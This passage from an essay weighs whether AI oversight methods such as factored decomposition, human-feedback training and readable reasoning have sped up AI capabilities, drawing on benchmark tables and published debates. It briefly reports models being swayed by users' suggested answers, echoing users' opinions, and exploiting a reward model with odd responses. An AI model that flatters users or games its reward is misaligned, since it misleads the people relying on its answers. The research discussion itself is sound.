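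The prompt for the final step of factored decomposition includes an instruction to treat the subanswers as correct and defer to them entirely, which probably explains part of the large effect of inserted mistakes (33.6%). Chain-of-thought decomposition reached 28.7% without that instruction, so the format of subquestions and answers appears to matter too.

### One question answered both ways

One example in the prompts asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The choices are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor. The chain-of-thought version identifies LeBron James as the scorer and Savannah Brinson as his wife, and answers Brinson. The second step, where the original question is still visible, already uses her maiden name.

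In the factored version, the work passes through three separate calls:

1. Asked which player holds the scoring record, a copy answers LeBron James.
2. Asked who LeBron James's wife is, another copy answers Savannah James.
3. Asked for Savannah James's maiden name, a third copy answers Brinson.

A final call compares these answers with the choices and picks Brinson. Both versions succeed, as expected of examples that the researchers selected or edited for quality. But the third copy had less information. Its context didn't include the answer choices, so it couldn't rule any out, and didn't mention that this Savannah James is married to a basketball player.

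If the third subquestion had asked only for "her" maiden name, the copy could not have answered it. The copy is prompted to reply "Unknown" when context is missing, with a question about the name of an unspecified dog as an example. In their tests, Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense on its own, got no answer, and then asked it again without fixing it.

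The same gap in context also prevents the copies from seeing a bad suggestion. Suppose the user says the answer is probably Alcindor, the birth name of the previous record holder, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. None of the three copies would see the remark, but it could still influence the calls that write the subquestions and combine the answers. This may be why factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points to suggestions.

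A model can also appear to behave well because it has lost context. In a separate test, users described their own opinions before asking a related question, and a model that ignored those opinions would have disagreed with them half the time. The tested model disagreed in 14.7% of cases with factored decomposition and in 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers don't count this as an improvement in faithfulness, because they suspect the model simply failed to write subquestions that would reveal what the user believed.

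### Splitting long tasks to raise performance

A year before the Anthropic study, researchers at Google used decomposition purely to get more answers right. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model break a problem into easier ones and solve them in order. Each call included the earlier subproblems and their answers, so the model didn't answer the parts in isolation and lost little context.

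One of their tests asked for the last letters of a list of words, joined together, so that "think, machine" gives "ke". With chain of thought, accuracy was 84.2% on four-word lists and 31.8% on twelve-word lists. With least-to-most prompting, accuracy was 94.0% and 74.0%, so the lead grew from about 10 points to 42. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples instead of two raised its accuracy on twelve-word lists to only 38.4%. On SCAN, a test of translating commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, the researchers used commands that required longer sequences than the usual training examples. Least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain of thought 16.2%. Both tasks are artificial and can be split in an obvious way, which favours the method.

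Length matters this much because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing *s* steps is *p*^*s*. At 99% reliability per step, that chance is about 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, dealt with this by correcting each step before the next one begins. Separate calls to the model propose an answer to the step until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. In the simplified case where a correct answer competes with only one wrong answer, and *p* is above one half, the chance *q* of choosing correctly is:

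*q* = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of two votes, *q* is about 0.9999, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 99%. This takes slightly more than two samples per step on average. If a developer used the same computation for two complete attempts and a perfect judge picked the better one, the chance of success would be only about 60% (1 − 0.63²).

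The team tested the method on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, the model received the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. They threw out badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because such answers tended to come from confused reasoning. The system made every move correctly. In earlier experiments by other researchers, leading models working alone had rarely got past five or six disks, which takes at most 63 moves.

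The puzzle suited the method because the steps were already defined and the strategy was in the prompt. The result therefore shows that a small model can carry out a very long plan reliably, but it is only weak evidence about whether the model could have made one. Voting also works only if errors are mostly independent, and one move, for no apparent reason, took 18 rounds of voting before an answer had a large enough lead.

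Long inputs can also make a model's answers worse, often well before they fill its context window, the maximum amount of text it can read at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a programming environment. At first, the model sees little more than the text's length and its opening. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces and call other copies of a model on those pieces.

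The researchers compared GPT-5 alone, a version that could use code but not call other models, and the full method. On OOLONG, the model must classify nearly every line of a long list and combine the results, and on OOLONG-Pairs it must consider nearly every pair of entries. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code only | Code and calls to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
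| Questions about a codebase | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

In the document test, the text was too long for GPT-5 to read, and most of the gain came from searching it with code. The OOLONG result is better evidence for decomposition, because the input fits in the model's context window and code alone lowered the score. Having separate calls classify the lines raised the score 12 points above that of GPT-5 alone. But each question cost 43 cents instead of 14, so the two methods didn't use equal computation.

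### When the cost becomes a gain

Answering a subquestion in a separate context excludes any text the subquestion omits, and the effect on accuracy depends on whether that text would have helped. Most of a short factual question is relevant to each of its parts, and answering it takes few steps, so errors have little chance to accumulate. Halfway through a million-move puzzle, the earlier moves don't help in choosing the next one if the current position is known. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as they lengthened the puzzle by adding disks, presumably because each model call still included about the same amount of text.

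Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the input from about 8,000 tokens to about a million on three tests, including OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs. Above about 16,000 tokens, their method consistently did better than GPT-5 alone. This is a rough threshold for when the method helps, and it will probably rise as models get better at reading long inputs.

Splitting a long task doesn't help by itself. Suppose the missing context lowers reliability from 99% to 97% per step. Without correction, the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 37% to 5%. If voting at each step continues until one answer leads by two votes, the chance rises to about 91%, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because if a subquestion omits a necessary fact, every copy that votes on it lacks that fact. When each vote is less than 50% likely to be correct, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

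A bad split can therefore produce a large tax even on long problems. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-Mini, a set of problems made of many interdependent parts. Their method raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, with most of the gain in logic and chess, but it lowered the score in mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. After the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, those two scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%, both higher than without the method.

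More layers of splitting can also spread mistakes. Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, scored 48.0% on OOLONG when it could call other models, but 26.0% when those models could make further calls. The researchers attribute the drop to errors in its code, which recurred at each level.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues were unsure how training a model to decompose questions would affect the trade-off between performance and faithfulness. Some evidence now suggests that it improves performance. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger model using their method, and the small model's scores improved by a median of 28% on tasks unrelated to the training. They didn't measure faithfulness, so a model trained this way might split questions more accurately and still ignore some of the answers.

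### Where the performance work came from

Decomposition proved useful for building stronger systems despite the 4.2-point tax. Oversight research may not deserve much credit for that, since, judging by the citations, most of the performance work seems to have developed independently of it.

Least-to-most prompting came before the Anthropic study, so it can't be a by-product of that study. Zhou and colleagues took the name from a teaching technique in educational psychology and presented the method as a remedy for a weakness of chain-of-thought prompting. In this case, oversight researchers borrowed from performance research. Radhakrishnan and colleagues cite least-to-most prompting among earlier methods that improved performance, along with 2010 work on IBM's question-answering system Watson. They present faithfulness as an additional benefit of decomposition.

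The million-step paper cites neither iterated amplification nor the Anthropic study among its 67 references. It draws on error correction in computing and on arguments for using many small models. It does claim that tiny, separate steps would make AI systems easier to audit and control, but it doesn't test this.

Zhang and colleagues compare their method with coding agents and other systems in which models call copies of themselves, and they don't cite iterated amplification either. They mention a 2021 paper by Wu and colleagues as an example of a method for long inputs that suits only one task. This is most likely OpenAI's work on summarising books section by section, which was oversight research. That passing citation is the only visible link to oversight research, and it is weak evidence of influence.

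The designs have meanwhile become very similar. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that open a local context for a subproblem, solve it there and return only the answer, much as factored decomposition does. The design comes from Yang and colleagues (2026).

Citations can miss ideas that people pick up in conversation, which makes any influence hard to trace. Still, the oversight research on decomposition probably added little to capabilities, because others were already developing the technique for their own reasons. Someone who inferred low spillover from the 4.2-point tax would have reached much the same conclusion, but by wrongly assuming that a method that lowers accuracy on short questions can't help people build stronger systems.

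## Human feedback training, its benchmark losses and its adoption

Alignment researchers did much of the early work on training language models with human feedback. Christiano and others at OpenAI began experimenting with it in 2017, and by 2022 the company's alignment team had used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The team reported that the training lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests, one of them by about 18 points. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained using similar methods, before the end of that year.

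### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps, which relied on about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. GPT-3 then went through further training, called fine-tuning, to imitate about 13,000 such examples.
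2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's responses from best to worst. A smaller model, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings.
3. The model from the first step went through reinforcement learning on 31,000 more prompts, with the reward model's scores as the reward.

The reward model gives each response a number *r*. Its training treats the chance that a contractor prefers response A to response B as 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. In the last step, the model *π* learns to maximise the average of:

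*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response, and *π*₀ is the model trained on demonstrations alone. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's responses become less typical of *π*₀. Without it, the new model could learn to give strange responses that happen to get high scores from the reward model.

### The losses and the repair

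The table shows results for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Each prompt included a few solved examples. In SQuADv2 and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage; in HellaSwag, it picks the most plausible continuation of a text; and in the translation test, it translates French into English. *T* is the loss in score relative to GPT-3.

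| Test | GPT-3 | Human feedback, no repair | Human feedback, with repair | *T* before repair | *T* after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 17.80 | −0.18 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 7.49 | 1.93 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 3.2 | −2.9 |
| Translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 13.35 | 3.17 |

To repair the benchmark losses, the researchers changed the last stage of training. Alongside the updates that raised the reward, they made updates that improved the model's predictions of ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data. They had also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger penalty for drifting from the model's starting point. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty didn't recover the losses on the smallest model, and it reduced the reward considerably. Mixing in pretraining data worked better but doubled the training time.

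The researchers wanted to fix the measured loss because, as Leike also argues, a high tax discourages adoption. This led directly to further work on the method, which continued elsewhere. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as models earned more reward. Of the remedies it compared, averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training gave the best trade-off.

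The table makes the repair look somewhat more effective than it was. When the prompts contained no solved examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the unrepaired model 13.1 and the repaired one 15.2, so most of the loss remained. A model trained only on the demonstrations scored 15.8, which suggests that most of the loss occurred before reinforcement learning began. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) also found that supervised fine-tuning lowered a model's average benchmark score, so the tax isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

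But the model trained on demonstrations had probably not become much worse at reading. With solved examples in the prompt, it scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly better than GPT-3. It may just have stopped giving answers in the expected form. DROP is scored with F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer and penalises extra words. For one sample question, about which age group had the second most people, the expected answer is "25 to 44". If a model replied "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44", a simple word count would give it an F1 of 0.40 instead of 1, although a person would probably find the reply just as good or better. Nobody has shown how much of the loss this explains, and the drop in translation scores may well be a real loss of skill.

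### What the users wanted

In the main evaluation, contractors compared responses to prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took about 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that human feedback did more to give customers what they wanted than making the model 100 times larger.

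*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* describes a "usability" tax that standard benchmarks miss, and counts it as strongly negative for InstructGPT, meaning that the training made the model more usable. Leike's method of converting a tax into computation indicates the size of this gain. The computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its size, so GPT-3 used about 135 times as much per word as the smallest InstructGPT model and was still the less preferred of the two. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers also preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, but he adds that the preference figures leave out any tax from content restrictions.

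In one example that Ouyang and colleagues published, they asked GPT-3 about the purpose of a list in a piece of code, and it wrote four multiple-choice options without picking one. It had learned to continue text from the internet, where a question like that often comes from an exam. InstructGPT explained what the list was for, though not quite correctly. When the researchers repeated the question, GPT-3 answered it about half the time. Much of InstructGPT's improvement probably came from getting the model to use abilities it already had.

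The benchmarks also covered only a small part of what customers did with the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of use, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57%. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two large collections of public language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time.

These comparisons favour InstructGPT in one respect, because its reward model was trained on the same contractors' judgements. But a separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. People also preferred it on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The fix for the benchmark losses made little difference to people's preferences, so they would also have chosen the model without it, which had lost 18 points on SQuADv2.

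### How the tax changed with model size

Anthropic's results differed from OpenAI's. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first tested a simpler method than human feedback, a prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. They used models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The prompt made small models considerably worse on two tests of writing Python code, but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered scores on Lambada, a language test, at every model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did.

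Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then tested the full method. Small models suffered what they call severe alignment taxes. The two largest models improved on prompts without solved examples and scored about the same on prompts with them. Trivia questions were the only exception. The same training also improved large models specialised in code, although the contractors had judged hardly any code. The gain was modest, however, and the model without feedback training did slightly better still when given a good prompt.

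Bai and colleagues warn that anyone who worked only with small models could draw the wrong conclusion about large ones. As one possible reason for the difference, they cite earlier research finding that larger models are less likely to lose old skills while learning new ones. Askell and colleagues suspect that the long prompt confused small models. Bai and colleagues' data collection may also explain part of the pattern. Their contractors mostly judged responses from models with 52 billion parameters, so the small models learned from comparisons between responses unlike their own.

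InstructGPT doesn't fit this pattern. The table below gives its losses before the repair, with solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| HellaSwag | 2.0 | 0.6 | 3.2 |
| Translation | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |

The largest model lost the most on all four tests, even as a share of its original score. The two companies used different data and mostly different benchmarks, but both used HellaSwag, where Anthropic's large models gained and OpenAI's lost. OpenAI's reward model had only 6 billion parameters and Anthropic trained much larger ones, which might explain some of the difference. Model size alone doesn't determine whether there is a tax. A result from a small model is weak evidence about a large one because the tax can shrink, grow or change sign as models get larger.

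This matters for the inference because *S*, the spillover, concerns the most advanced systems, while researchers often test new oversight methods on small models to save money. Methods that fail on small models can also work on larger ones. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano recalls expecting debate and decomposition to give interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He was wrong by about two orders of magnitude in model size.

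### How much the research sped up AI

Human feedback training could have accelerated AI by improving models, by making them easier to sell, or by producing a successful product that drew investment into the field. Christiano published his essay in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and commenters argued in detail about all three. Oliver Habryka made the strongest criticism.

Christiano argued that human feedback training was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training on good examples works nearly as well and developers had other makeshift ways to fix obvious problems. As the method became more valuable, he thought, it would become more certain that somebody would develop it anyway. He also thought that AI progress would later make up most of the delay from holding the method back, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest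 more suddenly.

Habryka replied that human feedback was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of additional investment in AI, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He said that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own pipeline for this kind of training in the year and a half before ChatGPT. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

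#### Better models

Two OpenAI models allow a rough test of how much reinforcement learning improved the models themselves. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the responses that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons showing a real but modest difference between the two. One commenter, who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year, noticed a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less obvious one after that.

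The comparison supports Christiano, though less than it seems to. The first improvement partly reflects a change of underlying model from GPT-3 to the stronger GPT-3.5, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Text-davinci-002 had also already been trained on human ratings, so the small difference between the two models suggests that reinforcement learning added little, but not that human feedback did. Commenters disagreed about whether "RLHF" should cover both kinds of training, and the size of the spillover depends partly on that definition.

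#### A product people would buy

The quality of a typical response may matter less for a product than how often the model says something embarrassing. Habryka argued that human feedback gives developers finer control over this, and that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another commenter guessed that the two kinds of training differ little in how well they produce good responses and more in how well they avoid bad ones. That difference would barely affect benchmark scores but would still determine whether a company is willing to release the model.

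As evidence, Habryka pointed to the first version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so erratically that he called it economically unviable. He relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models trained without reinforcement learning did not. One failed product doesn't settle the matter, especially since nobody outside Microsoft could confirm how it was trained.

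ChatGPT's popularity could also be explained by its being free and having a convenient chat window, whereas OpenAI had designed its earlier models for software developers. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained it on good example dialogues instead. In a Reuters report that Habryka quoted, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. That figure shows how large the product's effect was, but not how much of it was due to human feedback.

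#### Investment

Christiano at first called the figure of $10 billion unreasonable. Habryka then explained that he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was much too high.

Christiano then estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks sooner because of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly towards advanced AI than most investment does, and because he worried about a small chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies much fiercer.

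Estimating the effect of human feedback from ChatGPT's effect also requires deciding how much of ChatGPT's success the training caused. Habryka credited the training with at least half, which implies an effect of at least four to eight weeks. If Christiano was right that example dialogues would have worked almost as well, the training accounted for only a small share of even the one to four weeks he estimated. The two therefore disagreed more about how much the training contributed than about the amount of money, and benchmark scores don't help answer either question.

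A third commenter thought Christiano's argument was self-defeating, because his work on the method had made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and had done harm if they would not have. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", as it does in most of science and engineering. *S* likewise depends on how much sooner a result appears.

Habryka's evidence is stronger about the product than about the underlying models. ChatGPT could have been widely adopted with only a small improvement in those models, and Christiano is probably right that most of what made it impressive came from GPT-3.5. But a method that made the model safe enough to release, even a few months earlier than the alternatives, could have had most of the effect on investment that Habryka describes. Both men were guessing at the size of that effect, and Habryka's estimate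 was several times Christiano's.

### Which premise failed

OpenAI's customers got a model that was better at what they used it for. Someone who had read only the benchmark results in 2022 might instead have inferred that developers would have little use for human feedback training. That inference rests on the premise that developers do not adopt a method for its performance if it lowers performance, which looks false in hindsight. If "performance" means whatever customers are paying for, the premise holds, and the mistake was to measure performance with SQuADv2.

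A better-chosen benchmark would have shown no tax. *T* was strongly negative in the contractors' comparisons even before the repair, and OpenAI could have seen from its own records of customer use that reading comprehension and translation were unrepresentative of that use. The case therefore counts against careless measurement more than against the inference, which claims only that a *positive* tax implies low spillover.

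That defence has limits. The method trains for human preference, so a gain on that measure was nearly certain, and using it as the benchmark would make almost any version of the method appear to have no tax. The tax was real for customers who wanted translations. There was also no single correct benchmark in advance, because the most important use turned out to be conversation with the general public, while chat made up only 8% of the prompts in OpenAI's data. A researcher who wants to predict adoption from *T* has to guess what people will value after the product exists.

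If Habryka's memory is right, low interest from developers was as misleading about human feedback training as low benchmark scores were. He recalled that Christiano used to doubt the method would matter much commercially, because more capabilities researchers would otherwise have been working on it, but he warned that he might be misremembering. Christiano replied that he had always expected others to take it up, and that his group had worked on it before it was a big deal commercially.

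Even when a test measures an ability developers want, a loss on it does not always show that an oversight method adds little to capabilities. Developers want models that solve mathematics problems, and OpenAI's experiment with checkable solutions found a 20-point loss in that ability, but this result did not show how useful the verifier might be.

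## Readable reasoning as training material for other models

If readable solutions taught other models better than unreadable ones, a developer could give up some accuracy in one model to make others more accurate. The Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have done this with its R1 model, released in January 2025. It reported losing a little performance by making R1's reasoning more readable, then used that kind of reasoning to train six smaller models.

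### Why DeepSeek accepted a loss of performance

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an earlier model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the model marked off its reasoning from its answer. The researchers gave it no worked examples, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. (DeepSeek later revised the paper for a journal. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives the earlier figure of 71.0%.)

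R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek thinks this may be because most of the pretraining data was in those two languages.

For R1, DeepSeek first collected thousands of R1-Zero's solutions that were correct and reasonably readable. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the pretrained model on these examples and began reinforcement learning again, with an additional reward for keeping to one language:

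*R*_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought)

This is added to the rest of the reward. In mathematics, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Leaving aside the reward for format, a correct answer with 60% of its reasoning in the target language therefore earns 1.6, while a wrong answer entirely in that language earns 1. A wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one, whereas in OpenAI's prover-verifier game, the reward that improved legibility most could be higher for a wrong solution than for a correct one.

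DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, the model kept to one language, scored about the same in mathematics and did slightly worse in coding. The loss for R1 itself could have been larger or smaller, since an alignment tax can change with model size.

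DeepSeek accepted the loss mainly to improve its product. Mixed languages make reasoning harder to follow, and users tend to find a model's reasoning more engaging when it sounds like human thought in the first person. The researchers acknowledged that the first-person style might lead users to trust the model too much, and that human habits of thought might restrict whatever potential R1-Zero's raw reasoning has.

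A developer can therefore adopt a method for some other benefit even though it lowers performance. The premise that developers won't adopt such a method *for its performance* may still be true, but it supports the inference less, because engineers may keep improving a method whatever their reason for adopting it.

The table shows how scores changed over the main stages of R1's development. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

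| Model | Main addition | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Rewards for correct answers and format | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on readable examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| R1 | Broader training data and rewards for helpfulness | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

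DeepSeek built Dev1 from the pretrained model, not from R1-Zero, so Dev1 had missed R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The 19-point gap between their AIME scores is therefore not a tax for readability. Training on a few thousand edited solutions had raised the pretrained model's AIME score from about 16% to 59%. The final model scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA Diamond and higher on the other three tests. Too much changed between these two models to attribute either the losses or the gains to readability.

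### Distillation into smaller models

For distillation, DeepSeek sampled solutions from a version of R1 that had been through the first round of reinforcement learning. It kept only correct solutions and discarded those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 on tasks such as writing and translation. It then fine-tuned six open Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on the whole set.

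The distilled models did better than the original developers' instruction-tuned versions of the same models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, the two largest also did better than OpenAI's o1-mini at coding and mathematics.

Distillation may also work better for small models than direct reinforcement learning. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, cite several studies, including DeepSeek's, that found distillation cheaper and notably more effective. They also report their own average scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond. Reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the model's average from 39.2 to 40.8, while fine-tuning on about 17,000 of R1's solutions raised it to 46.6. The reinforcement learning lasted only 86 steps, so a longer run might have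 narrowed the gap.

The 17,000 solutions came from Bespoke Labs, a company that had collected R1's reasoning and used other models to tidy it. R1's written reasoning was valuable in its own right as training data. Within about a month of R1's release, researchers at Berkeley had used a set of such solutions to raise a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%.

DeepSeek's paper doesn't show how much readability contributed to this. The smaller models learned from a much stronger one, and DeepSeek had filtered the solutions for correctness as well as readability. The paper reports no comparison with a small model trained on R1-Zero's unedited reasoning. If such a model had done just as well, readability would have benefited users without improving distillation.

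### A teacher that already knows the answer

Cetin and his colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI trained a teacher model to write explanations for a student model to learn from. The teacher receives both a problem and its solution, so it doesn't have to solve the problem, only write an explanation that connects the two.

Its reward is *R* = *U* − 3*D*, calculated with the help of a student model that stays fixed:

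- *U* measures how well the student can predict the solution after reading the problem and the explanation. It is the average log-probability that the student assigns to the tokens of the solution, plus 0.01 times the lowest one.
- *D* measures how surprising the explanation is to a student that has seen only the problem. At each token, the researchers compare the student's predictions with the teacher's, using a standard measure of the difference called KL divergence. They take the average and add 0.01 times the largest value.

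Suppose the problem is 3*x* + 5 = 20. If the teacher immediately writes that *x* is 5, *U* is high, because the student only has to copy the number. But *D* is also high, because a student that hadn't seen the solution would not have predicted a 5 there. If the teacher first subtracts 5 from both sides and then divides by 3, the student could have predicted each step from the previous one, so *D* stays low.

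The teacher had 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1's size. Cetin and colleagues trained it for 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 mathematics and coding problems. They then fine-tuned new students on its unedited explanations and compared these students with others trained on R1's tidied reasoning about the same problems.

| Student | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
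|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | None | 10.0 | 74.2 | 33.3 | 39.2 |
| 7 billion parameters | R1's tidied reasoning | 20.0 | 82.0 | 37.8 | 46.6 |
| 7 billion parameters | The teacher's explanations | 23.3 | 82.8 | 42.4 | 49.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | Explanations from a teacher trained without *D* | 6.7 | 63.8 | 31.8 | 34.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | 53.2 |
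| 32 billion parameters | R1's tidied reasoning | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | The teacher's explanations | 66.7 | 93.4 | 59.6 | 73.2 |

The teacher's lead over R1 is small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the difference is one problem for each size of student. In a coding test, the smaller student did slightly better with R1's reasoning (36.1 against 34.6). The teacher also relied partly on R1, because Cetin and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples derived from R1's reasoning, and the student that supplied its reward had learned from R1 too. Even so, it is remarkable that such a small model could write training material about as good as R1's.

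Another of their experiments separates skill at solving problems from skill at teaching. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in the usual way to produce correct answers, then fine-tuned a student on its solutions. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the student averaged 38.6, slightly less than a model with no training at all. The average was 43.9 when GPT-4.1 mini first improved the format and structure of the solutions, and 50.5 with the specialised teacher's explanations. The specialised teacher probably solves fewer problems than the model trained for correct answers, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have chosen the worse source of training material.

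The 5.3-point gain from tidying is some of the better evidence that clearer writing helps a student model. It isn't conclusive, because GPT-4.1 mini is a more capable model and may also have corrected or removed faulty reasoning.

### How teaching differs from writing a checkable proof

Kim and Lee's translator, which rewrites a solver's solution as a checkable proof, has a similar task. Both systems are given an answer and rewarded according to how another model responds to their text. But Kim and Lee's verifier learns to reject misleading proofs, whereas the training of Sakana's teacher doesn't help the student recognise bad explanations. Given a wrong solution, the teacher would presumably still write whatever made it seem most natural.

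The teacher trained without *D* shows that text can be easy to check and still be poor training material. It learned to copy the solution from its prompt. In a published example about printing pages on both sides of a sheet, it repeated a tidy, correct solution with a short explanation of the formula and the code. That text would be easy to check, but students trained on such copies averaged 34.1, about five points below the untrained model.

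Adding *D* raised the average to 49.5. The term requires each step to make sense to a student that doesn't know where the explanation is going, which is a kind of legibility. It also restricts the teacher, which could otherwise get a high *U* by copying. Here, a constraint that makes one model's task harder clearly improves another model. But the constraint came from research on distillation, and Cetin and colleagues don't cite OpenAI's prover-verifier game, so their result provides little evidence about how much research on legibility for oversight contributes to capabilities.

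Training also made the translator's proofs shorter over the rounds, while the teacher's training led to explanations that were on average 39% longer than R1's tidied reasoning, partly because they often included extra checks of the result. A person who only wants to verify an answer might find these checks tedious.

### What students learn from flawed solutions

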